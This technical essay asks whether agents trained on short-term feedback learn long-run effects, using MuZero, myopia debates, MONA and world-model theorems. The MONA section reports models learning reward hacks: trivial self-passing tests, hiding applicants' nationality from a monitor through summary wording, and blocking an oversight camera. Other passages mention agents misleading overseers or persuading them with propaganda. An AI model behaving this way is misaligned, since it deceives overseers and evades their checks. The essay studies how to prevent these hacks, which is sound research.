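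A and B satisfy a condition that sounds even stricter, introduced in *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021). A model is properly value equivalent to the environment if it gives the correct value function for every policy in a chosen set. The paper proves that if the set contains every policy, any plan that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. There can still be many such models, and some of them are very inaccurate. If a feature of the state never affects the values, a model can predict anything about it. In one experiment with an agent in a grid of four rooms, a properly value-equivalent model had the agent moving diagonally. This was impossible in the real grid, but the model's errors balanced out so that every policy still had the right value.

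The overseer would get a reliable answer if the planner's decisions depended on that answer. A planner needs to know the cause of a harm when the best response depends on the cause. Suppose, for example, that the controller can also flush salt out of the soil, which does nothing for root disease. Heavy watering followed by flushing is then worth more in model A than in model B, so a planner with model B may make serious mistakes.

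Another solution is to add the question to the set of functions. Let v be 1 for a field with salty soil and 0 for any other field. The Bellman update for heavy watering is then 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 in model A and 10 in model B, so the models are no longer equivalent. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2020 that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true one remains, but this may take many functions. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, a model has 180 free transition probabilities. Even with policies that cover both actions, their bound guarantees only that five independent functions leave at most 100 dimensions of freedom and that ten leave none.

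*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) approaches the same problem from the other direction, starting with the values an agent has learned and adjusting a candidate world model until it is consistent with them. The paper hypothesizes that an agent trained to pursue a rich enough set of goals implicitly learns a single world model, which is as accurate as the agent's values. The irrigation controller pursues only one goal, so its values could fit many models.

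Designers have good reasons to accept models with such gaps. Predicting every detail uses some of an agent's limited capacity on things that don't affect its task. Grimm and colleagues (2020) also proved that fitting a model to observed transitions can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for learning to reach goals from recorded data, applies the same idea by requiring its predicted states to match the real future only in value.

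A good task score is weak evidence of how well an agent can forecast. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that a single test can't evaluate both an internal state meant for prediction and one meant for control. Researchers have to examine the predicted states to find out what a planner's model contains.

### What MuZero's model contains

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, the best-studied example of such a planner. MuZero plays board games and Atari games without starting from a model of how they work. One neural network turns what the program observes into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second network predicts the next hidden state and reward for any action. A third estimates the value of a hidden state and suggests promising actions. To choose a move, the program uses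 all three to explore a tree of possible futures.

MuZero's standard training never compares the predicted hidden states with later observations. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that the second network learns only from errors in predicted rewards, values and policies. In an additional experiment in the paper, MuZero also learned to predict observations. Its model became slightly more accurate, but its behavior did not change in any important way.

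MuZero's training therefore comes close to searching for a value-equivalent model. Grimm and colleagues (2021) showed that, for a simplified version of MuZero and under a smoothness assumption, reducing the training error also limits how far the model is from proper value equivalence. But this result covers only the policy MuZero is following, and their guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies.

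*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's learned model predicts the rewards of other policies. The researchers trained 30 copies of MuZero on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 copies on the Atari game Breakout. The model was generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and its errors grew as a policy became less like those that had produced the training data. MuZero's search partly avoids this problem because it favors actions to which the policy network already gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those. This doesn't help an overseer who asks what would happen under a different policy, for example if the farmer halved the watering.

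Those experiments measured predicted rewards, but Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined predicted states in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games (Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong). During training, the model ran only five steps ahead. Along with the model, they trained a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. They could then run the model more than five steps ahead, decode its predictions and compare them with what actually happened in the game.

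The decoder had no consistent effect on how well MuZero played. The table gives average game scores for Atari and Elo ratings for the board games, where the version without a decoder is set to 1,000.

| Game | Score with decoder | Score without | Decoded states in long rollouts | Effect of a much larger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 | Close to the real game, with some errors | Stronger play |
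| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 | Close to the real game, with some errors | Stronger play |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | Drifted away | Weaker play after thousands of simulations |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 | Drifted away | Weaker play after thousands of simulations |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | Drifted away | No change |

In the Atari games, decoded states stayed close to the real ones when the model had run for five steps, but not when it had run from the start of the game. Small moving objects became blurry or disappeared. Guei and colleagues suggest this may be because training never went beyond five steps. The fourth premise predicts this pattern, although the decoder itself caused some of the errors. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even when it decoded a real observation with no simulated steps. But these versions of MuZero had extra training to represent what was on the screen,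 so an ordinary version might represent even less of it.

MuZero still played well because its decisions depend on values, whose errors can partly cancel out when the search averages over many simulated states. In Go, some values were too high and others too low, so the average was much more accurate than the value of a single state far into a rollout. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range. MuZero also starts each search from a real observation, so errors from one rollout don't carry over into the next. Neither averaging nor restarting helps with a question about one distant state, because averaging improves the estimated value but doesn't restore a missing ball, and no new observations arrive during a rollout to year 15.

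In Gomoku, MuZero's values sometimes stayed correct when its hidden state no longer corresponded to any possible board. Black or White wins by placing five stones in a row, but MuZero's search sometimes continued past the end of the game. In one search tree, White completed a row after Black had already won. The boards decoded from such impossible positions were blurry, but the values still correctly indicated the winner for about ten steps after the end of the game.

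Within normal play, however, the board games count against the argument. Training ran the model only five steps ahead there too, but when it ran from the first move onward, its decoded positions followed the real game closely, although individual boards became blurry by 20 steps. A model trained on short rollouts can therefore still be useful over much longer ones.

Guei and colleagues attribute the difference to the simpler images in board games. The rules probably help too. Each move adds a stone in the same way throughout the game, and most stones stay where they are, so a model that has learned this rule can apply it repeatedly. The training signals also differed. In the board games, the value network learned from the final result, which can depend on any stone on the board, whereas in Atari it learned from five steps of reward plus an estimate of the rest. Salt buildup follows a rule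 at least as simple as placing a stone, so a long rollout might predict it well. But the controller's rewards in training never depend on the salt, so training on them doesn't push it to learn that rule.

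## Whether training on early feedback produces short-sighted thinking

The designers could make the irrigation controller's rewards depend on salt without waiting 15 years. Each morning an agronomist could score the day's watering, partly on how she expects it to affect the soil by year 15, and the designers could train the controller on that score. The feedback would arrive within a day but would depend on the agronomist's long-term forecast.

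### What myopia means

"Myopic" can describe an agent's training signal, its objective or its reasoning, and an agent can be short-sighted in one of these ways without the others.

*Open Problems with Myopia* calls an agent time-limited myopic if it has a "time discount rate of zero". This means a discount factor of γ = 0, so only the current step's reward counts. In economics, by contrast, a discount rate of zero means that the future counts in full.

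If that reward is the day's growth, the controller's objective counts only early outcomes. If the reward is the agronomist's score, γ is still 0 and the signal arrives just as early, but the score depends on the soil's expected state in year 15.

Myopic cognition is reasoning that ignores later consequences. *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that myopic training might produce it but doesn't guarantee it, and acknowledges that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

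Training on early feedback may not produce short-sighted thinking, because training acts on behavior and different aims can lead to the same behavior. A controller that aims for healthy wheat with no end date may water a field the same way as one that aims for growth over the next 120 days. If so, training on seasonal growth could produce either controller. Similarly, natural selection did not favor people for their effects a trillion years from now, yet some people care about the very distant future.

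An agent with truly short-term aims may also have a use for knowledge about later effects. In an example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button brings a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent with γ = 0 should press it. But suppose it concludes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and its total reward for the episode is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, the total is 0. An agent that accepts this reasoning will refrain, even though it counts only the current episode. Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. If a press still earns 1 but also reduces reward by 10 for agents after step 1,000, an agent should refrain once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that step. These are thought experiments, so they show only that a short-term objective doesn't logically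 rule out such reasoning.

### Who has to predict the long-run effects

In 2020, Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes an overseer's job much harder without a clear benefit for safety. Designers who train a Go program in the ordinary way only need to recognize who won, and the program learns which moves helped. To train it on immediate approval, somebody would have to judge each move as it was played, and so would need to understand Go better than the program. Similarly, if an agent sends an email, an overseer in ordinary training can wait for the reply before giving a high or low reward, whereas myopic training requires the overseer to decide at once whether the email was good.

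Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied that somebody has to predict long-run effects either way, because nobody can wait 100 years to give feedback on one action. He preferred to leave the prediction to the overseer, since an agent that makes the prediction itself may not choose what the overseer would consider good. He also thought that mistakes in approval were less dangerous than mistakes in a reward for outcomes. For example, a program in a boat-racing game learned to go around in circles because this earned points, but a person watching would not have approved.

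Ngo answered that approval has this advantage only while the agent does things people already understand. To train an agent that finds new strategies, the overseer must work out where its actions lead, and may be misled in the process. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts one of his examples, in which an agent plans a novel containing pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it and approve the plan, but one who doesn't read it can't predict the novel's effects as well and may have to reject good plans along with bad ones.

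The two agreed that their disagreement was about whether people can judge an action without estimating how good its consequences will be. Shah thought they could if the overseer was more capable than the agent, for instance because AI systems were helping the overseer.

They also agreed that myopic training need not lead to myopic cognition. The earlier example with yearly seasons shows why. Heavy watering brings a harvest of 10 instead of 8 but damages the field for good, and a controller with γ = 0 and the harvest as its reward chooses it. If the reward is instead the approval of an overseer who rates each action by its long-run value at γ = 0.9, which is 80 for light watering and 46 for heavy, the controller chooses light watering even though its own γ is still 0.

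Ngo pointed out that any approval scores can be converted into rewards for a far-sighted agent. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows, the equivalent reward is

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′).

For light watering, this gives 80 − 0.9 × 80 = 8. For heavy watering, which leaves a field with a value of 40, it gives 46 − 0.9 × 40 = 10. These are the original harvests. A far-sighted agent with these rewards and a myopic agent with the approval scores have the same best policy. Reasoning about later seasons could help either agent find it, but neither will necessarily reason that way, because in so small a problem an agent could simply learn to water lightly.

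### When the overseer waits before judging

Ngo also considered a compromise he called semi-myopia, in which the overseer watches what happens after a series of actions and then scores each action separately. The learning algorithm still has γ = 0, because it never credits an action with a later reward, but the scores now reflect real consequences.

The feedback horizon is then as long as the overseer's wait. If the agronomist scores the watering at the end of the season, the scores still won't reflect salt damage. An agronomist who waits 15 years will see the wheat fail and can mark down the watering that caused it, so errors about salt will reduce the controller's approval, and the first premise no longer holds. But 15 years is a long time to wait for a training signal. A simulator could shorten the wait, but the controller would then learn how salt behaves in the simulator.

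Waiting to score actions also gives the agent time to influence the overseer's judgment. If its first ten actions mislead the overseer about how good the situation is after the eleventh, the overseer may score all ten higher, and training will reinforce the deception much as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

### Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned approval-based training into a method and tested it. The method addresses reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward for behavior its designers don't want. In particular, it targets hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

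Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest discounted sum of rewards. MONA favors the action that maximizes

I(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here I is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Introducing an interview with David Lindner, a MONA researcher, Filan (2025) describes the approval as a human's sense of whether an action is generally good. A must not depend on what the action actually led to.

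When MONA trains a neural network, it splits each finished episode into single-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and then runs an ordinary update. A high reward in step two therefore never reinforces what the agent did in step one.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that this needn't make an agent perform worse. If the approval equals the true value of the next state under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In both cases the foresight comes from whoever supplies the approval.

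They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments.

| Environment | The task | The hack | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven Development | Write tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | Write correct but trivial tests | Learned the hack | Did not |
| Loan Applications | Summarize an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the summary | Learned the hack | Did not |
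| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole on a small grid | Block the camera that ends the episode, then push in a second box | Learned the hack | Did not |

The first two environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode. In Test-driven Development, the model wrote ten tests and then its code. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code depended mainly on the share of the model's own tests that it passed. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on tests it hadn't written. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. Gemini could already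 solve such problems, so the researchers had told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

In Loan Applications, a monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers invented the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's finances in 70% of cases and nationality in all of them. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored higher, while its penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had learned to describe the same finances more favorably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality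 did not affect its score.

Both methods used the same rewards in these two environments. They differed only in whether the second step's reward could reinforce the first step.

Camera Dropbox allowed longer episodes, of up to 50 steps on a 4×4 grid. The agent gained 1 for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The researchers varied how many steps of reward the agent optimized, from one (MONA) to the whole episode. For approval, they used the value function of a policy that behaved as intended, with random errors added in some runs. Longer optimization horizons made the hack more likely. When approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. With no approval, the agents with the shortest horizons failed to solve the task.

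However, a longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that optimizes one step gets a total reward of 91, while one that optimizes two steps gets −91. A short-sighted agent can also stumble on a multi-step hack if the first step happens to bring immediate reward, so MONA doesn't guarantee that such hacks won't occur. It also doesn't address single-step hacks, such as code that just lists the expected answers to the tests.

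*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the published code for that environment and confirmed the contrast between MONA and ordinary training with PPO. It also added several ways to learn the approval signal instead of computing it from a known good policy. The reproduction supports the original result, but only in the simplest of the three environments.

None of these experiments measured what the agents could predict. With either method, the language model tried out multi-step hacks during training, but MONA didn't reinforce them. Farquhar and colleagues expect that an agent may have all the information it needs for a hack and still not carry it out, because later rewards don't count in its current choice. The MONA results are therefore evidence that myopic training can produce short-sighted choices, but they don't show what such an agent knows about later events.

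### Learning the overseer's forecast

Training on the agronomist's approval would reward the controller for learning something about year 15. But that approval depends on what the agronomist expects to happen, and the agronomist may be wrong.

Suppose the agronomist approves any watering schedule that should keep the wheat alive for 15 years. This allows the soil to gain 7.5 / 15 = 0.5 tonnes of salt per hectare a year. The agronomist believes that drainage removes 4.6 tonnes a year, and so approves schedules that bring in up to 5.1 tonnes. Drainage really removes 4.5 tonnes, so at 5.1 tonnes the salt increases by 0.6 tonnes a year, and the wheat fails after 7.5 / 0.6 = 12.5 years.

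If more water means more growth in the current season, the controller earns the most reward with the 5.1-tonne schedule. A controller that had the correct salt balance and acted on it would water less, lose some growth and gain no extra approval. Training would therefore push the controller toward the agronomist's mistake.

The first premise is thus true of errors about the salt, which don't affect the controller's reward, but false of errors about the agronomist's opinion of the salt, which reduce it. When the overseer asks whether the wheat will last 15 years on this schedule, training has prepared the controller to say yes. If the overseer is the agronomist, the answer only repeats what they already believed. A farmer who knows little about salt might still benefit, since an agronomist's opinion is usually better than a guess.

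The controller could also have both a model of the agronomist and the correct salt balance, learned in some other way. Christiano and colleagues worried about this situation, in which a system could answer with either what it has worked out or what a human would believe. Approval training rewards the controller for answering with what the agronomist would believe.

How closely the approval follows the real outcome depends on how the overseer decides on it. Farquhar and colleagues list six methods, ordered roughly from most to least safe. In the irrigation example, these methods require the controller to predict quite different things.

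| How the agronomist decides on approval | What the controller has to predict |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the job in person | The agronomist's forecast of salt under the agronomist's own watering |
| Estimates how useful the action is if the controller carries on | The agronomist's forecast of salt under the controller's watering |
| Asks a research team or sets up a prediction market | The forecast of the team or the market |
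| Takes over the watering in a simulator | Salt in the simulator under the agronomist's watering |
| Lets the controller carry on in a simulator | Salt in the simulator under the controller's watering |
| Waits and measures the real field | Salt in the real field |

The last method is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning, so it removes MONA's protection. The protection can also fail before that point. In Loan Applications, the researchers based the approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. The hack came back because the model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality in its decision.

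Protecting against reward hacking therefore conflicts with teaching the agent about the distant future. The safest methods keep the real outcome out of the training signal, but that outcome would correct the agronomist's figure for drainage. The conflict is partial, because MONA excludes only the results of the agent's own actions. The agronomist can still study old records from fields that farmers watered themselves, and approval based on better knowledge of salt will teach the controller more accurate forecasts.

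MONA also limits how far an agent's foresight can exceed the overseer's. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had difficulty producing that move, because nobody would have approved it in advance. An agent that noticed an unfamiliar way for salt to leave the soil would face the same obstacle.

### When selection looks further ahead than the reward

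Later outcomes may still shape an agent with γ = 0 and short episodes if its designers choose among several finished agents. In the button example, a learning algorithm that credits each press with only that episode's reward will favor pressing, because pressing always earns 1 more than refraining. But if the designers run several agents for many episodes and keep the one with the highest average reward, they will choose an agent that never presses, which averages 0, over one that always presses, which averages −9.

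David Krueger and colleagues tested for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). The paper is recommended in comments on *Open Problems with Myopia* as a way to reveal hidden non-myopic behavior. In a test based on the prisoner's dilemma, an agent could give up some reward now to get more in the next step. An agent with γ = 0 should not do this, but some learned to when the researchers added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the weaker learners in a group with copies of the stronger ones. Agents that used Q-learning, a common method that learns a value for each action, sometimes did it too. The researchers prevented this by moving the learners between environments, so that any later benefit went to a different learner.

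Selection of this kind could produce an irrigation controller that limits salt buildup. If a water authority ran 20 versions of the controller on separate fields for 20 years and kept the one whose field still grew wheat, it would probably choose one that used less water, even if no daily reward reflected the salt. The feedback horizon would then be 20 years. An overseer who wants to know the horizon therefore has to ask how the designers chose the final version as well as how they trained it.

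### The feedback horizon of language-model agents

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The error in each prediction is known immediately. This looks like the purest form of early feedback, yet Farquhar and colleagues point out that the resulting models can write coherent paragraphs.

Training a model to predict the next word can also teach it to prepare for later words, because the calculations it makes at one word remain available when it predicts later ones. An error on a later word can therefore change how the model learns to process an earlier word. Wu, Morris and Levine, in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), removed this influence and compared the results with normal training. On an artificial task designed to reward preparation, normally trained models made calculations that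 were useful only later. On ordinary text, small models showed little sign of this and seemed to rely mostly on information that was also useful for the current word. Preparation increased with model size. The study tested preparation for later parts of the same text, so it is only weak evidence about how models forecast events in the world.

Developers then use reinforcement learning. A person or another model may score a reply, or a program may check whether the agent has completed a task, such as fixing a software bug. People who score replies often consider likely consequences, so their scores resemble the agronomist's approval. An automatic check measures only what has happened by the time it runs. If a task ends after an hour, the feedback horizon is about an hour, even if people will use the software for decades.

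Some older software, for example, stores the time in a format that can't represent dates after January 2038. An agent that uses this format today will pass every test that doesn't involve a later date. The error doesn't lower the agent's score in training, just as salt doesn't lower the irrigation controller's score in its first season.

The evaluation organization METR publishes "time horizons" for AI models, but these measure how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete. A model that can do a day's programming may have had no feedback on what happens a day after it finishes.

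## What an agent must learn about the world, and what it learns anyway

According to the argument's second premise, an agent doesn't accurately learn things it can get wrong without losing reward. Testing this means asking how much an agent must know about the world to succeed in it, which researchers have debated for decades. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view, that the world is its own best model and an agent can act intelligently by reacting to what it senses.

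In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues point out that the 1970 theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Under strong assumptions, it shows that a good regulator acts without randomness. But a regulator that takes the same action in every state also meets that condition, and it needn't contain any information about the system. Their own theorem establishes a stronger connection between success and knowledge.

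### Success at many goals

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states. Each action in each state has a fixed probability P of leading to each possible next state. The agent always sees the full state and can get from any state to any other.

The agent receives goals instead of rewards. A goal may be to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Several such sub-goals can form a sequence, and the number of them is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either carries out a series of repairs or finds an engineer.

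The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it achieves every goal with at least 90% of the highest possible probability. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent has a failure rate of at most δ on all goals of depth up to n, its choices are enough to work out every transition probability to within

√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

The permitted error shrinks as goals get deeper. With δ = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 can be off by 0.075 at depth 101 but only by 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Whatever its design or training, an agent this good at so many goals must have a policy that contains accurate information about how the environment works.

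### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an old water pump fails on 30% of the days it runs, and a mechanic repairs it each time. A questioner who doesn't know this figure asks the agent to run the pump on 50 days and bet on the number of failures. The agent chooses its bet by its first action. One action succeeds if there are at most k failures, and the other succeeds if there are more than k.

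The agent's first action reveals its choice. When k is small, a competent agent bets on more than k failures. The questioner raises k until the agent switches. An optimal agent switches at k = 15, the median number of failures, and dividing 15 by 50 gives the correct probability, 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which is why the bound includes δ.

The goal's depth is 101, because each of the 50 days adds two sub-goals (running the pump and getting the required result) and the opening action adds one. Depth counts sub-goals, so it differs from both the planning depth and the effective horizon. A shallow goal can take years, because the agent only has to reach some sub-goals "eventually".

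Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behavior, ten agents for each amount, and then gave them either-or goals. Every group included goals at which the agents failed completely, so the agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions. Even so, the average error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4%.

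| Depth of the goals used | Average error after 500 training steps | After 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Goals deeper than 50 improved accuracy little, because the agents' own knowledge limited it. These agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that a questioner can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that an agent without an explicit model will develop one.

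### A pump that fails once in a thousand days

A newer pump has a 0.001 chance of failing on any day. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the permitted error is

√( 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 / (100 × 0.9) ) ≈ 0.0047.

This is almost five times the probability, so the theorem allows any estimate from 0 to about 0.0057. Suppose the overseer asks whether the pump will fail at least once in the next 15 years, or 5,475 days.

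| Daily chance of failure | Chance of at least one failure in 15 years |
|---|---|
| 0, the lowest permitted estimate | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 42% |
| 0.001, the true value | 99.6% |
| 0.0057, the highest permitted estimate | Over 99.99% |

Competence at depth 101 therefore leaves the overseer's question completely open. Over 50 days, the pump has a 95% chance of never failing, so a competent agent bets on no failures. An agent that believes the pump can't fail makes the same bet and does equally well. A failure becomes more likely than not only over about 700 days. The formula rules out an estimate of zero only at depths above about 2,200, and guarantees an estimate that puts the 15-year chance of failure above 90% only at a depth of about 6,600.

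Richens and colleagues recognize that agents with limited depth needn't learn about rare transitions. But a daily probability that hardly affects a short task can determine the answer to a question about what happens over 15 years. So saying that an agent "has a world model" isn't very informative. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends stating the tolerance, the horizon and the set of questions the model must answer. In its example, a model for deciding whether a drawer will open can leave out the drawer's texture but must include the possibility of a latch.

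### Agents with short-term goals or only one goal

The theorem gives only a trivial bound at depth 1, so Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem about myopic agents, whose goals all concern the next state. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy does not narrow the possible range of any individual transition probability.

Suppose a controller wants the soil to be moist tomorrow. The probability of moist soil might be 0.9 with watering and 0.2 without, or it might be 0.5 with watering and 0.4 without. The controller should water in both cases, so its choice doesn't reveal which probabilities are right. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effects, so every policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

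A myopic policy still contains some information, since it shows that no other action would have had a better chance. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much a policy reveals in a setting closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. They consider the goals in the first theorem unnatural, and instead study an agent that maximizes a single reward function over states. If every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, learning the optimal policy provides exactly

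S × log₂ A bits

of information about the environment, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is 10 bits, one for the better action in each state. Such an environment has 180 free transition probabilities, so the policy leaves most of the facts about it undetermined.

The formula applies to discounted rewards, rewards over a fixed number of steps and long-run averages, and it doesn't contain the discount factor. By this measure, a far-sighted agent's policy reveals no more than a short-sighted agent's, though it may reveal different facts. The irrigation controller has only one reward function, so this result describes it better than the theorem about many goals.

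None of this proves the second premise. The results concern the minimum an agent must know to act as it does, and an agent can know more than that. The optimal myopic agent might have a perfect world model, but its success isn't evidence that it does.

### What the theorems assume

The many-goals theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out permanent damage, which overseers often ask about. If salt permanently ruined the field, the theorem wouldn't apply to the controller, however many goals it could achieve.

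Even where the theorem applies, the agent may be unable to use the information its policy contains. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent plans with this model or knows what it contains. To recover the model, the questioner has to pose a series of goals for each combination of state, action and next state, and then calculate the probabilities. Their small test environment has 2,000 such combinations. Answering the question about year 15 would also require running the recovered model forward. An agent could achieve all its goals without being able to do any of this when asked.

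The procedure can also miss knowledge when an agent has a good model but plans badly and fails many goals, because its choices then poorly reflect what it knows. Richens and colleagues suggest a variation for recovering an agent's own model, even a wrong one, by assuming that the agent acts nearly optimally by that model's standards. An overseer could then learn what the agent expects without relying on what it says, although rare events would be as hard to detect as before.

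Other researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves similar results for agents that do well on average over a range of tasks. The proof also turns predictions into bets, and shows that a successful agent can't often choose wrongly when one outcome is much more likely. If the agent sees only part of the state, it needs a memory that works like a set of beliefs about the rest. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that aren't told which task or environment they face, so they have to infer this from experience and remember the relevant information.

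*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. Another result, for agents that don't act randomly, needs only goals with two alternatives, and its error shrinks faster, roughly as log(n)/n. Rare events remain difficult, though. One such goal offers a choice between a failure on the first day and N days without failure. For the newer pump, an optimal agent prefers the days without failure until N exceeds about 6,900, or nearly 19 years.

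Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state. The result holds even if all states look the same to the agent. The goals refer to the hidden states, and the agent can achieve them by choosing its first action correctly and then moving at random. To choose correctly, it has to know the odds, but it may never find out whether it succeeded. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the odds.

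Moving at random works because the agent has unlimited time. Cifuentes warns that a time penalty or a discount factor might make this result false. The original theorem's goals are not discounted either, so neither result establishes what an agent with a low discount factor must know.

### Learning from human records

An agent may also learn facts that it doesn't need for its task, and language models are the clearest case. Zhu observes that their training text contains many descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, although predicting the next word isn't designed to teach a model how environments change. Depending on the passage, the same training can teach a model which action people choose in a situation or what happens after they take it.

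Events that happened decades apart can appear close together in a text. A history of a farming region may mention a new canal and then, in the next sentence, the fields that farmers abandoned 30 years later because of salt. Training corrects a model at once if it fails to predict the second sentence, so the model can learn about slow processes without waiting for them to happen.

Suppose developers build an irrigation controller from such a language model and then train it on daily crop growth. No reward depends on long-term salt damage, but the model has already read about it. If "cost" means lost reward, as in the original argument, the second premise is false for this controller. If a defender of the argument also counted errors in predicting text as costs, the second premise would hold but the first would be false, because the model was penalized for mistakes about distant effects when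 it learned to predict text.

Still, knowledge from text is mostly general. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the factual knowledge of current language-model agents as implicit in their weights and partly unreliable. It separately treats knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, which it says these agents get from the results their tools return. Agronomy texts explain that salt builds up where drainage is poor and give rough figures for how much salt wheat can tolerate. They don't contain this field's drainage rate, so the controller could warn the farmer about salt but would need local measurements to estimate when the wheat will fail.

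Human records also contain human mistakes, and they contain little about effects nobody has seen before. Pretraining therefore weakens the second premise most for language-model agents and well-documented processes, such as salt buildup. It doesn't weaken the premise for a controller that has learned only in its own simulator. How accurately language models can forecast is a separate question, which requires testing them.

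### Distant facts that affect rewards today

Other people's forecasts can make a distant event matter now. Suppose the irrigation controller's daily reward is the change in the market price of the field. Buyers expect the same profit from wheat every year and discount it at a yearly rate d. If they learn that the wheat will fail after T years and the land will then be worthless, the price immediately falls by the fraction

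1/(1+d)^T.

| Years until the wheat fails | Fall in price at 5% a year | Fall in price at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48% | 24% |
| 30 | 23% | 6% |
| 50 | 9% | 1% |

A controller with γ = 0 would then lose reward today if its watering would ruin the field in 15 years. The first premise is false for this controller, so the second no longer gives a reason to expect ignorance. A bank or an insurer can have the same effect if it raises its charges because it expects trouble later.

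This works only if buyers know about the salt and the price responds to the controller's watering. If the buyers are wrong about the salt, the controller loses nothing by sharing their mistake, as with the agronomist's approval. But a price can combine the knowledge of many people who have money at stake, and it reflects the distant future more when buyers are patient.

Like a value function, a price doesn't show the cause of a problem, so the controller may learn to water less without learning that the problem is salt. Learning about the long run from prices is most relevant to agents that trade, manage property or run businesses. Land prices make no difference to a controller rewarded for crop growth unless they affect the crop.

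### Simple rules that keep working

An agent can sometimes predict the distant future by learning a rule it needs for the near future, as MuZero's model did in Go.

An irrigation controller could do the same with salt. Suppose it learns to predict its sensor readings and measures a salt gain of 0.5 tonnes per hectare in a year, accurate to within 0.1. If salt keeps building up at that rate, the soil will reach 7.5 tonnes per hectare in 12.5 to 19 years. The controller has learned something useful about year 15 from one year of data, even though none of its rewards depends on that year.

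The rule may change, however. If drainage slows by 0.05 tonnes each year, a change too small for this controller to detect at first, the soil reaches 7.5 tonnes during the eleventh year. The theorem about many goals excludes this case by assuming that the transition probabilities never change, but that assumption may not hold in a real field.

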